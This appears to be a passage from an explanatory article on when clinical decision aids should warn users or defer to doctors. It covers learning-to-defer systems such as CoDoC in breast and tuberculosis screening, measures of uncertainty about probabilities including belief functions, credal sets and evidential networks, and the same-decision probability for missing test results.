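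*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) traces the modern theory to El-Yaniv and Wiener, who in 2010 studied how much coverage a system must give up to reach a target accuracy. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv extended the idea to deep neural networks. They used the network's highest output probability as its confidence score and set a threshold on that score to keep the error rate below a chosen limit with high probability. According to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), researchers often summarize such systems by the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage. This area averages accuracy over all levels of coverage, including many that no hospital would use.

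In practice, the threshold may depend on workload. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review, lists a 2023 study by Dahlblom that simulated several ways of using an AI's risk score. For one, the researchers chose the cut-off in advance so that the AI alone would clear about half of the examinations. Such a target controls how much work radiologists do, but it doesn't ensure that they get the cases where they are better than the AI.

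### Learning to defer

Chow's rule uses the same penalty for rejection in every case. But the person's accuracy and the aid's both vary from case to case, and they may vary in different ways.

Suppose an aid and a doctor each read the same 1,000 X-rays. Half show possible hairline fractures, on which the aid is right 60% of the time and the doctor 50%. The other half are tilted images, on which the aid is right 80% of the time and the doctor 95%. The aid alone gets 700 right and the doctor alone 725. If the doctor decided every case where the aid is less than 70% sure, the doctor would get the hairline fractures, and the two together would get 650 right. If the doctor decided the tilted images instead, they would get 775 right, even though the aid is more confident about those images.

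Learning to defer is a way of finding such a rule from data. A program learns from past cases how likely the aid and the person each are to be right, and it passes on the cases where the person is more likely to be right. *DeferredSeg* (2026) credits Madras and colleagues with the formulation for human experts. In Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), the program needs only samples of the expert's decisions, alongside the usual training data. Minimising the team's errors directly is intractable because the number of errors jumps as cases move between the aid and the person. Mozannar and Sontag therefore gave the program a smoother quantity to minimise, which leads to the same best rule if there is enough data.

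Designers can also train the aid itself to make up for the person's weaknesses. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) analyses the benefit of doing this instead of minimising the aid's average error. In the X-ray example, suppose retraining raised the aid's accuracy on hairline fractures to 70% but lowered it to 60% on tilted images. The aid alone would get only 650 right, but with the doctor reading the tilted images, the total would rise to 825.

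These calculations assume that the doctor has time for every case. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with experts who have limited capacity, so whether a case is worth passing to them depends on how busy they are. If a queue raised the cost of the clerk's time in Chow's example from $20 to $40, the machine should answer whenever it was at least 60% sure. The system in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* also has to learn from feedback that arrives late and depends on which cases it passes to the experts.

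### Deferral in breast and tuberculosis screening

Google researchers developed CoDoC, a deferral system that adds a small program to a diagnostic AI to decide when to defer. It leaves the AI itself unchanged because hospitals often cannot modify one they have bought. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of CoDoC on breast and chest X-rays.

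That program needs three inputs for each past case, according to *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023): the AI's confidence score from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease), the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient had the disease, for example from a biopsy. It doesn't use the images themselves. From these inputs it estimates how the AI and clinicians compare at each score, and a setting controls how much it weighs missed disease against false alarms. Typically, the AI decides cases with very low or very high scores, and clinicians decide those in between.

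If the records contain few cases of disease, many cut-offs fit them equally well, so CoDoC smooths its estimates before choosing the cut-offs. Smoothing made almost no difference with large sets of records, but on a small American set it gave better results on new cases than a plain search for the best cut-offs.

The main test used British records of 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. British screening uses double reading, in which two readers interpret each mammogram and a third opinion may settle the result.

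| Who decides | Cancers detected | Women without cancer cleared | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC with first reader, set to reduce false alarms | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC with first reader, set to find more cancers | 72.6% | 91.8% | 0.34 |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

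The first reader was slightly less accurate than the AI overall, but total accuracy still rose by about 2.5 percentage points when the reader judged only the 15% of mammograms that CoDoC handed over. On those mammograms, the reader must have been right about 17 percentage points more often than the AI (2.5 / 0.15 ≈ 17).

When CoDoC was set to find more cancers, it made more mistakes in total than the AI alone. It found about 32 more cancers but also raised roughly 530 more false alarms, or about 17 for each extra cancer. That trade is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is at least 17 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, so the number of correct answers is a poor guide here. Chow addressed the same problem by weighting different kinds of error separately.

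CoDoC also helped with an AI that was much weaker than the radiologists. In an American data set, radiologists detected 96.7% of cancers and cleared 84.5% of women without cancer, while the AI detected 86.7% and cleared 70.0%. With CoDoC, detection stayed at 96.7% and the share of women correctly cleared rose to 90.9%, while radiologists read fewer than half of the examinations. But the test set included only about 30 women with cancer, so one more missed case would have lowered the detection rate by about three points.

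In a test on tuberculosis, five commercial AI systems and a group of radiologists had read chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Bangladesh to decide who needed a laboratory test. All five systems did better than the radiologists. CoDoC still improved three of them, clearing between 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points more of the people without tuberculosis, but it did not improve the two best.

Dvijotham and colleagues then checked whether any rule based on the confidence score could have helped those two. They let CoDoC defer in up to ten ranges of scores and learn from the test answers. Even with that advantage, it barely beat the AI alone. A developer could run the same check before adding flags to an aid, because a confidence score that fails it cannot support a useful warning, wherever the developer sets the threshold.

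All these results come from old records. The readers had made their decisions without knowing that an AI would pass the case to them, so the results don't measure how people respond to a flag.

### What studies found in 2025 and 2026

A Dutch study used deferral to save work without losing accuracy. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes how Verboom and colleagues applied an AI to 41,469 past mammography examinations. The AI produced both a probability of cancer and a measure of its uncertainty. When its uncertainty was low, the AI's decision was used alone, and two radiologists read the rest. The researchers set the thresholds on half the data and tested them on the other half.

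The AI was certain about 38% of examinations. The combined system detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for double reading, and recalled almost the same number of women. The AI confidently cleared only one examination in which the radiologists had found cancer. The uncertainty measure separated easy cases from hard ones. The chance that the AI would rank a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen normal examination was 96% when it was certain and 87% when it was not. The AI was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts, whose mammograms are also harder for radiologists to read.

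*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) found that ordinary learning to defer, in which a program chooses between the AI and an unaided radiologist, can fail to improve on the AI alone. The study used 324 chest X-rays that several radiologists had checked for 14 conditions, both with and without an AI's help. The program and the AI alone were each right 92.0% of the time, compared with 91.9% for unaided radiologists and 92.3% for radiologists with the AI's help.

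Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the program had a third option, a radiologist who saw the AI's output. It passed 38% of the cases to people, so on those cases they must have been right about 14 percentage points more often than the AI. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two-way version failed because it fitted its small training set too closely, but they did not test this. They also had to pool the radiologists' readings into one composite expert, so the result may not hold for an individual doctor. On two larger data sets, where the researchers simulated both the AI's answers and the AI-assisted readings, the two-way version beat every baseline and the three-way version did better still.

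One version of the program reached 97.5% using only the condition the reader was looking for, without examining the X-ray, and no other version did better. The gain came from learning whether the reader or the aid was better at each condition. A metarule could express this as a short list of conditions for which users should ignore the aid.

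## Can uncertainty about a probability be measured?

Deferral systems such as CoDoC learn from past cases which new cases to pass to a person. Lehner and colleagues suggested a warning that doesn't require past cases. The decision aid would flag a recommendation when the probability behind it is uncertain. To do this, the aid would need to quantify that uncertainty as well as the probability.

Pearl argued in 1987 that an ordinary probability model already supplies this number. For the gambler's coin, which is probably fair but may land heads 60% or 40% of the time, the doubt is the average squared distance of the possible rates from 50%:

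> variance = 0.8 × 0² + 0.1 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.002

The standard deviation, or square root of the variance, is about 4.5 percentage points. For a coin from someone's pocket it is practically zero, because such coins are rarely loaded. The same probabilities determine both the 50% and the spread around it, so Pearl saw no need for a separate theory of "probabilities of probabilities".

He called the possible facts that would change a probability "contingencies". A probability is uncertain if some contingency is fairly likely and would change it a lot. New evidence can therefore increase the uncertainty. For example, proof that the gambler had loaded the coin, without showing which side it favored, would leave the probability of heads at 50% but raise the variance to 0.01.

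A bet on one toss depends only on the average probability of heads, but over several tosses the variance also matters, and it indicates how much there is to learn about the coin. Two tosses of the gambler's coin match slightly more often than two tosses of an ordinary one (50.4% compared with 50%). After ten heads in a row, the chance of another head is 54% for the gambler's coin and still about 50% for the ordinary one.

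### What counts as a reason for doubt?

The size of the spread depends on which contingencies the designer includes. Pearl credited the statistician Bruno de Finetti with warning that a clever choice of contingencies can produce any spread. For example, a hidden bell might be set to ring if and only if the coin lands heads. Hearing the bell would move the probability of heads to 100%, and silence would move it to 0%, but nobody loses confidence in an ordinary coin because they learn that the bell exists.

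Pearl therefore counted only an event's direct causes and the other possible causes of the evidence already observed, and excluded the event's consequences. He also changed the gastric cancer example, in which the specialist starts with a 10% figure and many unanswered questions. If the patient refuses to answer any of them, nothing can change the 10%, but that doesn't make the figure more trustworthy.

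Pearl's definition awkwardly implies that the chest-infection aid's probabilities for all three patients are free of doubt. The aid's network has one cause, the type of infection, and four consequences, so it contains no contingencies. The first patient's missing X-ray doesn't count as one because it is a consequence, nor does the 2% rate for the urine marker, which the table lists as a fixed number. A blood clot would count, as another possible cause of the fever, but the network doesn't include it. A model contains its own higher-order uncertainty only if its designers include the sources of doubt.

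*A Perspective on Confidence and Its Use in Focusing Attention* (Heckerman and Jimison, 2013), first presented at a workshop in 1987, uses a definition that suits warnings better. It is based on how far a probability might move because of anything the decision maker could find out or work out before deciding. That includes the X-ray, if it can be done in time.

They used de Finetti's example of a football fan who has to estimate the chance that a team will win. The chance depends on whether the star player is suspended, the field is dry and the players will get a bonus. It ranges from 40% to 70% and averages 53%. Someone offers the fan a bet that pays $5,000 for a win and costs $5,000 for a loss, so accepting it is worth $300 on average.

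Suppose the fan can wait until the three facts are known. There is a 14% chance that all three will go against the team, which would lower the chance of winning to 40% and give the bet an expected loss of $1,000. The fan would then decline the bet and avoid that loss, so waiting is worth 0.14 × $1,000, or $140. If the 53% didn't depend on anything the fan could discover, waiting would be worth nothing. Heckerman and Jimison concluded that a lack of confidence in a probability "should serve as a flag" that more information might be valuable. They also compared this value with the cost of getting the information, and a metarule should do the same.

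### Belief functions

These methods require a probability for every possible outcome. Belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, can leave some belief uncommitted.

Suppose a laboratory test works 80% of the time and is always right when it works. The other 20% of the time it is broken, and its result is uninformative. If the test indicates a bacterial infection, 80% of the belief goes to "bacterial". The other 20% is not evidence for a viral infection, so it goes to "bacterial or viral". This 20%, which is not assigned to either answer alone, is called the ignorance mass.

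Each answer then has a belief, which is the mass committed to it, and a plausibility, which is all the mass that doesn't contradict it. When the only uncommitted mass is the ignorance mass, plausibility is belief plus ignorance. Here "bacterial" has a belief of 80% and a plausibility of 100%, while "viral" has a belief of 0% and a plausibility of 20%.

Pearl objected that the masses had no clear empirical meaning. He wrote that the theory might remain "purely tautological" until it explained how observations determine them. He also gave the counterexample of a defective machine that produces 49% two-headed coins, 49% two-tailed coins and 2% fair ones. A coin from this machine has a 50% chance of landing heads, but few people would feel confident in that figure. Because all the frequencies are known, belief-function theory assigns no mass to ignorance and gives 50% with no interval around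 it, just as it does for an ordinary coin.

If the first two tosses are a tail and a head, the coin must be fair. The chance of heads is still 50%, but people now trust that figure. Pearl's variance falls from 0.245 to zero, while the ignorance mass stays at zero.

The example shows that the ignorance mass doesn't measure this kind of doubt. The intervals could still measure something else, and Pearl inferred that they must have a different origin. The machine is fully described and the only unknown is which coin came out, whereas with the laboratory test, nobody has said how common bacterial infections are when the test is broken. A doctor might want a warning in both situations. Pearl's other complaint is harder to answer, because an aid that reports 20% ignorance needs a procedure for arriving at that figure.

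### Credal sets and overlapping ranges

A credal set is a set of probability distributions, used when the evidence does not single out one. An answer's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest probabilities that the distributions in the set give it. If the set comes from a few models, these are the smallest and largest of the models' probabilities for that answer, as *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) explains.

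The second patient's 70% probability of a bacterial infection depends on how often viral patients have the urine marker. If the designers accept any rate from 1% to 4%, the probability of a bacterial infection ranges from 54% to 82%, and that of a viral infection from 18% to 46%. These ranges don't overlap, so the aid can still report that a bacterial infection is more likely. But the 60% threshold for antibiotics falls within the bacterial range, so the aid should withhold its antibiotic recommendation.

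If the designers also accept a rate of 5%, the bacterial range becomes 48% to 82% and the viral range becomes 18% to 52%, so the two overlap. A common rule, interval dominance, discards an answer only if its upper probability is below another answer's lower probability. This rule keeps both answers here, so the aid abstains even from naming the more likely infection.

*Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) uses a stricter type of rule. Its system returns enough answers that the probability of including the right one reaches a chosen level under every distribution in the set. If the probability of "bacterial" ranges from 54% to 82%, that answer alone meets a 50% requirement, but a 90% requirement means returning both answers.

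The ranges can widen quickly when a calculation has several uncertain inputs. In an example from Heckerman and Jimison, one event has a probability of 40% to 60%, and a second has a probability of 30% to 80% if the first happens. The probability of both is then 12% to 48%. A range also doesn't show which values are likely, so an aid that uses cautious ranges throughout may abstain on almost everything.

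Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the size of a credal set. One common measure is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set, where entropy is a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For a yes-or-no question, a range of 40% to 60% gives a difference of 0.03 bits, while a range of 80% to 100% gives 0.72 bits, although both are 20 points wide. González-García and colleagues criticise this difference for lacking a clear meaning and propose measuring the greatest distance between any two distributions in the set instead. A metarule that warns above some level of doubt could flag different patients depending on which measure its designer picked.

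### A rule learner that can abstain

FERL, a rule learner introduced in *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026), has a definite procedure for setting the ignorance mass. It learns a tree of if-then rules that a case can satisfy partly. For example, the condition "temperature above 38°C" might hold fully at 38.5°C, at half strength at 38°C and not at all at 37.5°C. For its larger trees, FERL repeatedly resamples the training data and finds the best cut-off each time. The more the cut-off varies, the wider the range of values over which the condition partly holds. A rule's firing strength is the product of the strengths of its conditions.

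Suppose a rule predicts a 90% chance of bacterial infection and a 10% chance of viral infection. FERL multiplies both figures by the firing strength and assigns the rest to ignorance.

| | Rule fires at 0.8 | Rule fires at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass on bacterial | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Mass on viral | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Ignorance mass | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Bacterial, belief to plausibility | 0.72 to 0.92 | 0.27 to 0.97 |
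| Viral, belief to plausibility | 0.08 to 0.28 | 0.03 to 0.73 |
| Output | Bacterial | Both (abstention) |

FERL keeps every answer whose plausibility is at least as high as the greatest belief. When the rule fires at a strength of 0.8, the plausibility of "viral" is 0.28, below the 0.72 belief in "bacterial", so only "bacterial" remains. At 0.3, the plausibility of "viral" is 0.73 and the belief in "bacterial" is 0.27, so both remain. On its own, this rule gives a single answer only if it fires at a strength above about 0.56.

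A rule that fires fully leaves no ignorance mass, even if it predicts 55/45 and returns a single answer that is wrong 45% of the time. The ignorance mass therefore can't replace the ordinary probability, and a metarule should check both. The ignorance mass would also fail to flag the patient with the blood clot if his findings fully satisfied a rule for bacterial infection. FERL has a separate score for unfamiliar cases.

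Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested FERL on 30 public data sets. Its largest version was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the next-best rule learner. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to interpret, reached 86.6%. FERL gave a single answer in 74% of cases, and its output included the right answer 92% of the time. The naive credal classifier, an older method based on credal sets, gave a single answer in 91% of cases, but its output included the right answer only 81% of the time.

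These averages imply that FERL's single answers were right about 90% of the time or more. In the other cases, its best guess would have been right at most 65% of the time. The overlap rule therefore flagged much weaker advice. Withholding that advice would help any user who could get more than 65% of those cases right.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Several rules usually apply to one case, and FERL combines their masses with Dempster's rule. This method multiplies the masses from the different rules, discards the products of masses that support contradictory conclusions, and rescales the rest to add up to 100%. It assumes that the rules are independent pieces of evidence, but a rule lower in the tree repeats all the conditions of the rules above it and adds more.

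Counting the same rule more than once raises belief without adding any information about the patient. If the 90/10 rule that fires at 0.3 is counted three times, the ignorance mass drops from 70% to 36%, belief in a bacterial infection rises from 27% to 59%, and the system answers instead of abstaining. If the rule is counted ten times, ignorance drops to 4% and belief rises to 94%, which is higher than the rule's own prediction of 90%.

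The same thing happened in the experiments. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez combined the evidence from the same trees in three ways. The second and third used only the rules at the ends of the branches. The third also used a "cautious" method from earlier work that keeps repeated evidence from adding up.

| Evidence combined | Average ignorance | Single answers | Output includes right answer | Best guess right |
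|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rules, Dempster's rule | 0.07% | 99.9% | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| End rules only, Dempster's rule | 22.9% | 74.3% | 92.3% | 83.2% |
| End rules only, cautious method | 37.2% | 24.0% | 96.8% | 69.6% |

With all the rules, FERL almost never abstained, although nearly a fifth of its answers were wrong. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez chose the second method because it gave the best balance. This is a sensible way to design a classifier, but Pearl's objection still partly applies, because the same trees and cases give an average ignorance of almost zero, 23% or 37% depending on the method, and no observation shows which figure is correct. Even with the chosen method, FERL's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 16 percentage points on average.

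### Training a network to report its doubt

Most neural networks don't have explicit rules that could supply an ignorance mass. In evidential deep learning, designers instead train a network to output a distribution over probabilities. For a question with two answers, the output works like a count of imaginary past cases. Counts of 7 bacterial and 3 viral cases give a 70% probability with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, while counts of 700 and 300 give the same probability with a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

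Ordinary training produces good probabilities because the loss function scores each prediction against what happened. Suppose 70% of similar patients have a bacterial infection, and the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for bacterial, 0 for viral). A prediction of 70% has an average loss of 0.21, while predictions of 60% and 80% each average 0.22. The true probability gives the lowest loss, so training moves the network towards it.

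Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) proved that this doesn't carry over to the spread. Many evidential methods average the loss over the whole distribution that the network outputs. With squared error, that comes to:

> average loss = loss at the mean probability + variance of the distribution

The variance adds 0.019 to the loss for counts of 7 and 3, but only 0.0002 for counts of 700 and 300. Since a narrower distribution always has a lower loss, training pushes the spread towards zero regardless of how many cases the network has been trained on.

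Designers usually counter this by adding a penalty for narrow distributions, but the size of the penalty then largely determines the amount of doubt in the network's output. Bengs and colleagues simulated a learner that estimates how often a fair coin lands heads. They measured the doubt in its best-scoring output on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to about 10 (every probability equally likely).

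| Size of penalty | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

A learner with a penalty of 0.1 gives the same uncertainty score after 1,000 tosses as a learner with a penalty of 10 does after 100,000. With a penalty of 0.1 or more, uncertainty decreased as the sample grew, so these results are somewhat more favorable to the method than the paper's conclusion that uncertainty does not decrease. But someone who sees a score of 4.9 cannot tell how much evidence is behind it without knowing the penalty.

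### Why a better loss function won't solve it

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether some other loss function could reward an accurate report of doubt, and concluded that there seems to be none. Their theorems cover two broad families of loss functions but, as they acknowledge, not all possible ones.

Pearl's coins illustrate the basic obstacle without the theorems. A loss function compares each prediction with one outcome, like a bet on a single toss. Suppose one person thinks the coin is ordinary and another suspects it may be biased, as with the gambler's coin. Both give heads a probability of one half, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. Therefore, no loss function can make a narrow distribution the uniquely best report for the first person and a wide distribution the uniquely best report for the second. More tosses of the same coin would distinguish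 the two beliefs, but each patient has only one infection, which gives the aid a single outcome.

Bengs and colleagues inferred that learning about higher-order uncertainty requires a prior, meaning a stated view of which probabilities were likely before the data came in. In the urine marker example, the recommendation for the second patient reverses if more than 3.1% of viral patients carry the marker, and the designers found it in two of 100. The chance that the true rate is above 3.1% depends on their prior. It is 39% if they started by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and 28% if they used another standard prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%.

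Either figure would justify a warning. If the designers had instead found the marker in 20 of 1,000 patients, both priors would give about 2%. The designers can therefore measure this doubt, but when they have little data, the result depends partly on the prior, an assumption they can't check against that data.

### Can an inaccurate measure still be useful?

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) compared the uncertainty estimates of evidential networks with how much an ordinary network's predictions vary when it is trained many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size. Such repeated sampling is rarely practical with real data, so they created artificial data with known probabilities and drew 100 training sets.

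Networks trained on the averaged loss without a penalty showed almost no uncertainty. Adding a penalty increased it, but the amount still differed substantially from the standard, especially where there were no training data. None of the penalties tried, from 0.001 to 0.5, eliminated this difference. Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget", meaning that it fixes the total uncertainty across the training cases, whatever the right amount would be.

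Some evidential methods score only the mean of the distribution. Counts of 7 and 3 then have the same loss as counts of 700 and 300, so training doesn't determine the spread. When Jürgens and colleagues trained such a network 40 times from different random starting values on the same 1,000 cases, the counts varied widely from run to run.

The standard covers only the doubt that comes from limited data, and Jürgens and colleagues don't present it as the true amount of doubt. Aids built from fresh samples of patients, all labelled either bacterial or viral, would still leave out blood clots.

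Evidential networks often achieve good results despite these criticisms. Jürgens and colleagues suggest this is because many tasks require only a ranking. For example, an aid that flags the most uncertain tenth of cases needs to put the cases in roughly the right order, but it doesn't matter if every score is three times too high. Bengs and colleagues also acknowledge that most studies report good results, though they think the reasons are not always clear.

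The comparison by Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez gives some support to this defence. The error rate averaged over all levels of coverage was 7.3% for an evidential network and 9.2% for FERL, but 6.3% for the random forest, which wasn't trained to output a distribution over probabilities. Part of these differences comes from overall accuracy, so they don't show which system best ranks its predictions by uncertainty.

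A designer using such a score in a metarule can choose the cut-off from past cases, as with any other confidence score. But the designer should not tell doctors that a probability is "70%, give or take 14 points" unless someone has checked the 14 separately. Caprio and colleagues, citing Jürgens and colleagues, accept that treating the concentration of an evidential network's output as a calibrated measure of uncertainty "requires separate statistical justification".

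Their system combines the predicted probabilities from several evidential networks into a credal set, so its measure of uncertainty depends on how much the networks disagree. They also offer a version that needs less computation, in which a single network puts a range around each prediction. They set the width of that range by comparing this smaller version with the larger system on separate cases. This limits, on average, how far the smaller version can understate the risks that the larger one calculates. Neither version protects against a mistake that all the networks in the larger system share, because their predictions will then agree and the credal set will be small.

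## What should an aid do when data are missing?

Lehner and colleagues listed missing data as a sign that a recommendation may be unreliable. The simplest metarule for missing data counts the missing test results. The earlier example flags a patient if at least half of the tests are missing, so it flags the first chest-infection patient, who has a fever and a raised white-cell count but has had neither the X-ray nor the urine test.

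A fourth patient has a raised white-cell count and a shadow on the X-ray. Nobody has taken his temperature or tested his urine, so he also has two blanks and gets the same flag. The aid gives him a 78% chance of a bacterial infection. If he had no fever and no urine marker, the figure would drop only to 63%, still above the 60% threshold for antibiotics. The missing results could not change the recommendation, so the flag is pointless.

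Real guidelines have the same feature. *Impact on Quality of Documentation and Workload* deals with reports from tumor boards, the meetings at which specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. Under the breast cancer guideline, details of the lymph nodes are essential if the cancer has not spread to other organs. If it has, they are irrelevant to the choice of primary treatment, so it doesn't matter if the report omits them.

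### The same-decision probability

A better measure than the number of blanks is the same-decision probability, the probability that the recommendation would stay the same if the unobserved variables became known. Darwiche and Choi introduced it in 2010. Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014), in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, give the formula

> same-decision probability = Σ [P(d | e, h) ≥ T] × P(h | e)

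where d is the hypothesis, e is the evidence so far, T is the threshold for acting, and the sum runs over every possible combination h of the missing values. The square bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The formula therefore adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that would keep the aid above its threshold.

The first patient has four possible combinations:

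| X-ray | Urine marker | Chance of this combination | Probability of bacterial infection | Antibiotics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Present | 4.1% | 96% | Yes |
| Shadow | Absent | 60.9% | 86% | Yes |
| Clear | Present | 1.4% | 70% | Yes |
| Clear | Absent | 33.6% | 39% | No |

The recommendation stays the same in the first three rows, so its same-decision probability is 66.4%. The fourth patient's is 100%. The second and third patients also score 100%, because they have no missing tests. The measure doesn't account for the second patient's advice depending on one doubtful table entry, or for the third patient's blood clot.

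Chen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two unreliable sensors. The hypothesis influences one quantity, which influences a second, and each sensor measures one of these two quantities. Both sensors read positive, which makes the hypothesis 88% likely, well above the threshold of 60%. The unobserved variables are the sensors' conditions. Each sensor could be working correctly, stuck on positive, or showing the opposite of the true value.

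| First sensor | Second sensor | Chance of this scenario | Probability of hypothesis | Same decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Truthful | 78.11% | 90% | Yes |
| Stuck | Truthful | 9.64% | 82% | Yes |
| Lying | Truthful | 0.11% | 10% | No |
| Truthful | Stuck | 9.64% | 90% | Yes |
| Stuck | Stuck | 2.14% | 50% | No |
| Lying | Stuck | 0.12% | 10% | No |
| Truthful | Lying | 0.11% | 90% | Yes |
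| Stuck | Lying | 0.12% | 18% | No |
| Lying | Lying | 0.01% | 10% | No |

The condition of the second sensor matters only if the first is stuck, in which case the decision depends entirely on it. The decision stays the same in four of the nine scenarios, and their probabilities add up to 0.975. That is the chance that the missing data would leave the decision unchanged, while the chance that the hypothesis is true remains 88%. Even a recommendation that no missing data could change can be wrong fairly often.

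### Why distance from the threshold isn't enough

Chen and colleagues also give the example of a system that detects intruders with four sensors. It starts from a 50% chance of an intrusion and raises the alarm when its estimate reaches 55%. The first two sensors are weak, each reading positive in 55% of intrusions and 45% of the time when there is no intrusion. The corresponding figures are 60% and 40% for the third sensor, and 65% and 35% for the fourth.

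If the two weak sensors read positive and nobody has checked the others, the chance of an intrusion is 60%. If the two stronger sensors read positive instead, it is 74%. Both figures pass the threshold, so a system that uses only these figures treats the two situations alike. But the same-decision probability, which is the chance that checking the remaining sensors would leave the decision unchanged, is only 53% in the first situation. It is 100% in the second, because negative readings from the weak sensors could not outweigh positive readings from the strong ones.

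The 74% is also further from the threshold, but a safety margin would not do the same job, because it measures the strength of the existing evidence and ignores the strength of the evidence still to come. Chen and colleagues show this with two other sets of sensors and a threshold of 50%. In one set, the evidence so far gives a probability of 0.775, but the same-decision probability is only 0.781, because the unread sensors would reverse the decision if both read negative. In the other, the evidence so far gives a probability of just 0.599, but the same-decision probability is 1.0, because the unread sensors are too weak to reverse the decision even if both read negative.

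However, these numbers exaggerate the contrast. According to the published sensor tables, two negative readings would lower the first system's probability to 49.6% and the second's to 50.9%. The threshold lies between these figures, so the formula counts the first decision as reversed and the second as unchanged. The 53% in the intruder example is just as sensitive to the threshold. One combination of readings, which has a 23% chance of occurring, leaves the probability of an intrusion at 54.7%. Lowering the alarm threshold from 55% to 54% would therefore raise the same-decision probability from 53% to 76%. *Same-Decision Probability* (Renooij, 2018) studies how the measure responds to changes in the threshold. A designer who uses the measure in a metarule should at least try a few nearby thresholds before choosing when to warn.

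The formula also leaves out how much a changed decision would be worth. Chen and colleagues describe two investments where, on current information, the best choice is to keep the money in the bank and earn $500,000. In both, learning two more facts before deciding would raise the expected profit to $1.18 million. The same-decision probability is 60% for one investment and 99% for the other, where there is a 1% chance of discovering an enormous opportunity. The information is worth $680,000 on average in both cases, though Chen and colleagues suggest that a cautious investor may not want to spend money on such a small chance. A doctor, however, would want to know about a 1% chance that a missing test would reveal a fatal but curable disease. A metarule should therefore also account for the value of the missing information, as in Heckerman and Jimison's football bet.

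### Choosing the next test and computing the answer

The same calculation can show which missing test to get. If the first patient had only the urine test, the average same-decision probability afterwards would still be 66%. With only the X-ray, it would rise to 99%. A useful flag for this patient would show a one-in-three chance that the missing tests would reverse the advice, and that little of this uncertainty would remain after the X-ray.

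A less informative item can be the better choice. In *Optimal Feature Selection for Decision Robustness in Bayesian Networks*, Choi, Darwiche and Van den Broeck describe a program chair who wants to accept only papers that are at least 60% likely to be good. After reading both reviews of a paper, the chair would accept it only if both were positive. But the chair has time to read only one of the reviews or a summary by a third person. The summary contains the least information about the paper's quality, but it leads to the same decision as the two reviews for 92% of papers, compared with 90% for either review alone, because it reflects whether the reviewers agreed.

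An aid with four tests has few combinations to check, but each extra yes-or-no item doubles the number. The chest-infection aid is a naive Bayes network, a simple structure in which the findings are independent given the diagnosis. Even for these networks, computing the same-decision probability is NP-hard, and no known method is efficient in every case. For Bayesian networks in general, Choi and colleagues place the problem in a harder class than computing an ordinary probability.

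Chen and colleagues developed an exact method that often avoids checking most combinations of the missing findings. In a naive Bayes network, each finding adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds. The program fills in the missing findings one at a time and works out the highest and lowest totals that the rest could produce. In one example with three missing findings, the decision stands if the total is at least zero. A positive result for the first adds 3.0, and the other two can subtract at most 1.22 each, so the total cannot fall below 0.56. The program can therefore count all four combinations of the other two findings as keeping the decision without checking them.

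For a network with 1.6 million combinations, this method took 0.18 seconds, while checking every combination took 643 seconds. For another with 1.6 billion combinations, the method took 15.5 seconds, while checking every combination had not finished after 20 minutes. The method worked less well on artificial networks with 100 variables, 25 of them missing, but it still solved more than 70% of these networks within two hours.

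Choi and colleagues cite work from 2014 in which Gimenez and colleagues used the measure to evaluate diagnoses based on mammograms. *Fast adaptive structured reporting for decision support in radiology*, a Stanford dissertation, describes a related system that gives radiologists feedback while they write their reports. The system's statistical models link the radiologist's observations to image features and diseases, so it can detect incorrect, incomplete or inconsistent entries. Feedback at this stage helps because a radiologist who still has the image on the screen can supply a missing observation immediately.

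### When a blank carries information

The same-decision probability for the first patient is calculated on the assumption that the chance of the X-ray being missing doesn't depend on what it would have shown. Statisticians call such data "missing at random". Test results that are missing because a laboratory closes at weekends can meet this condition, even though the closures are predictable.

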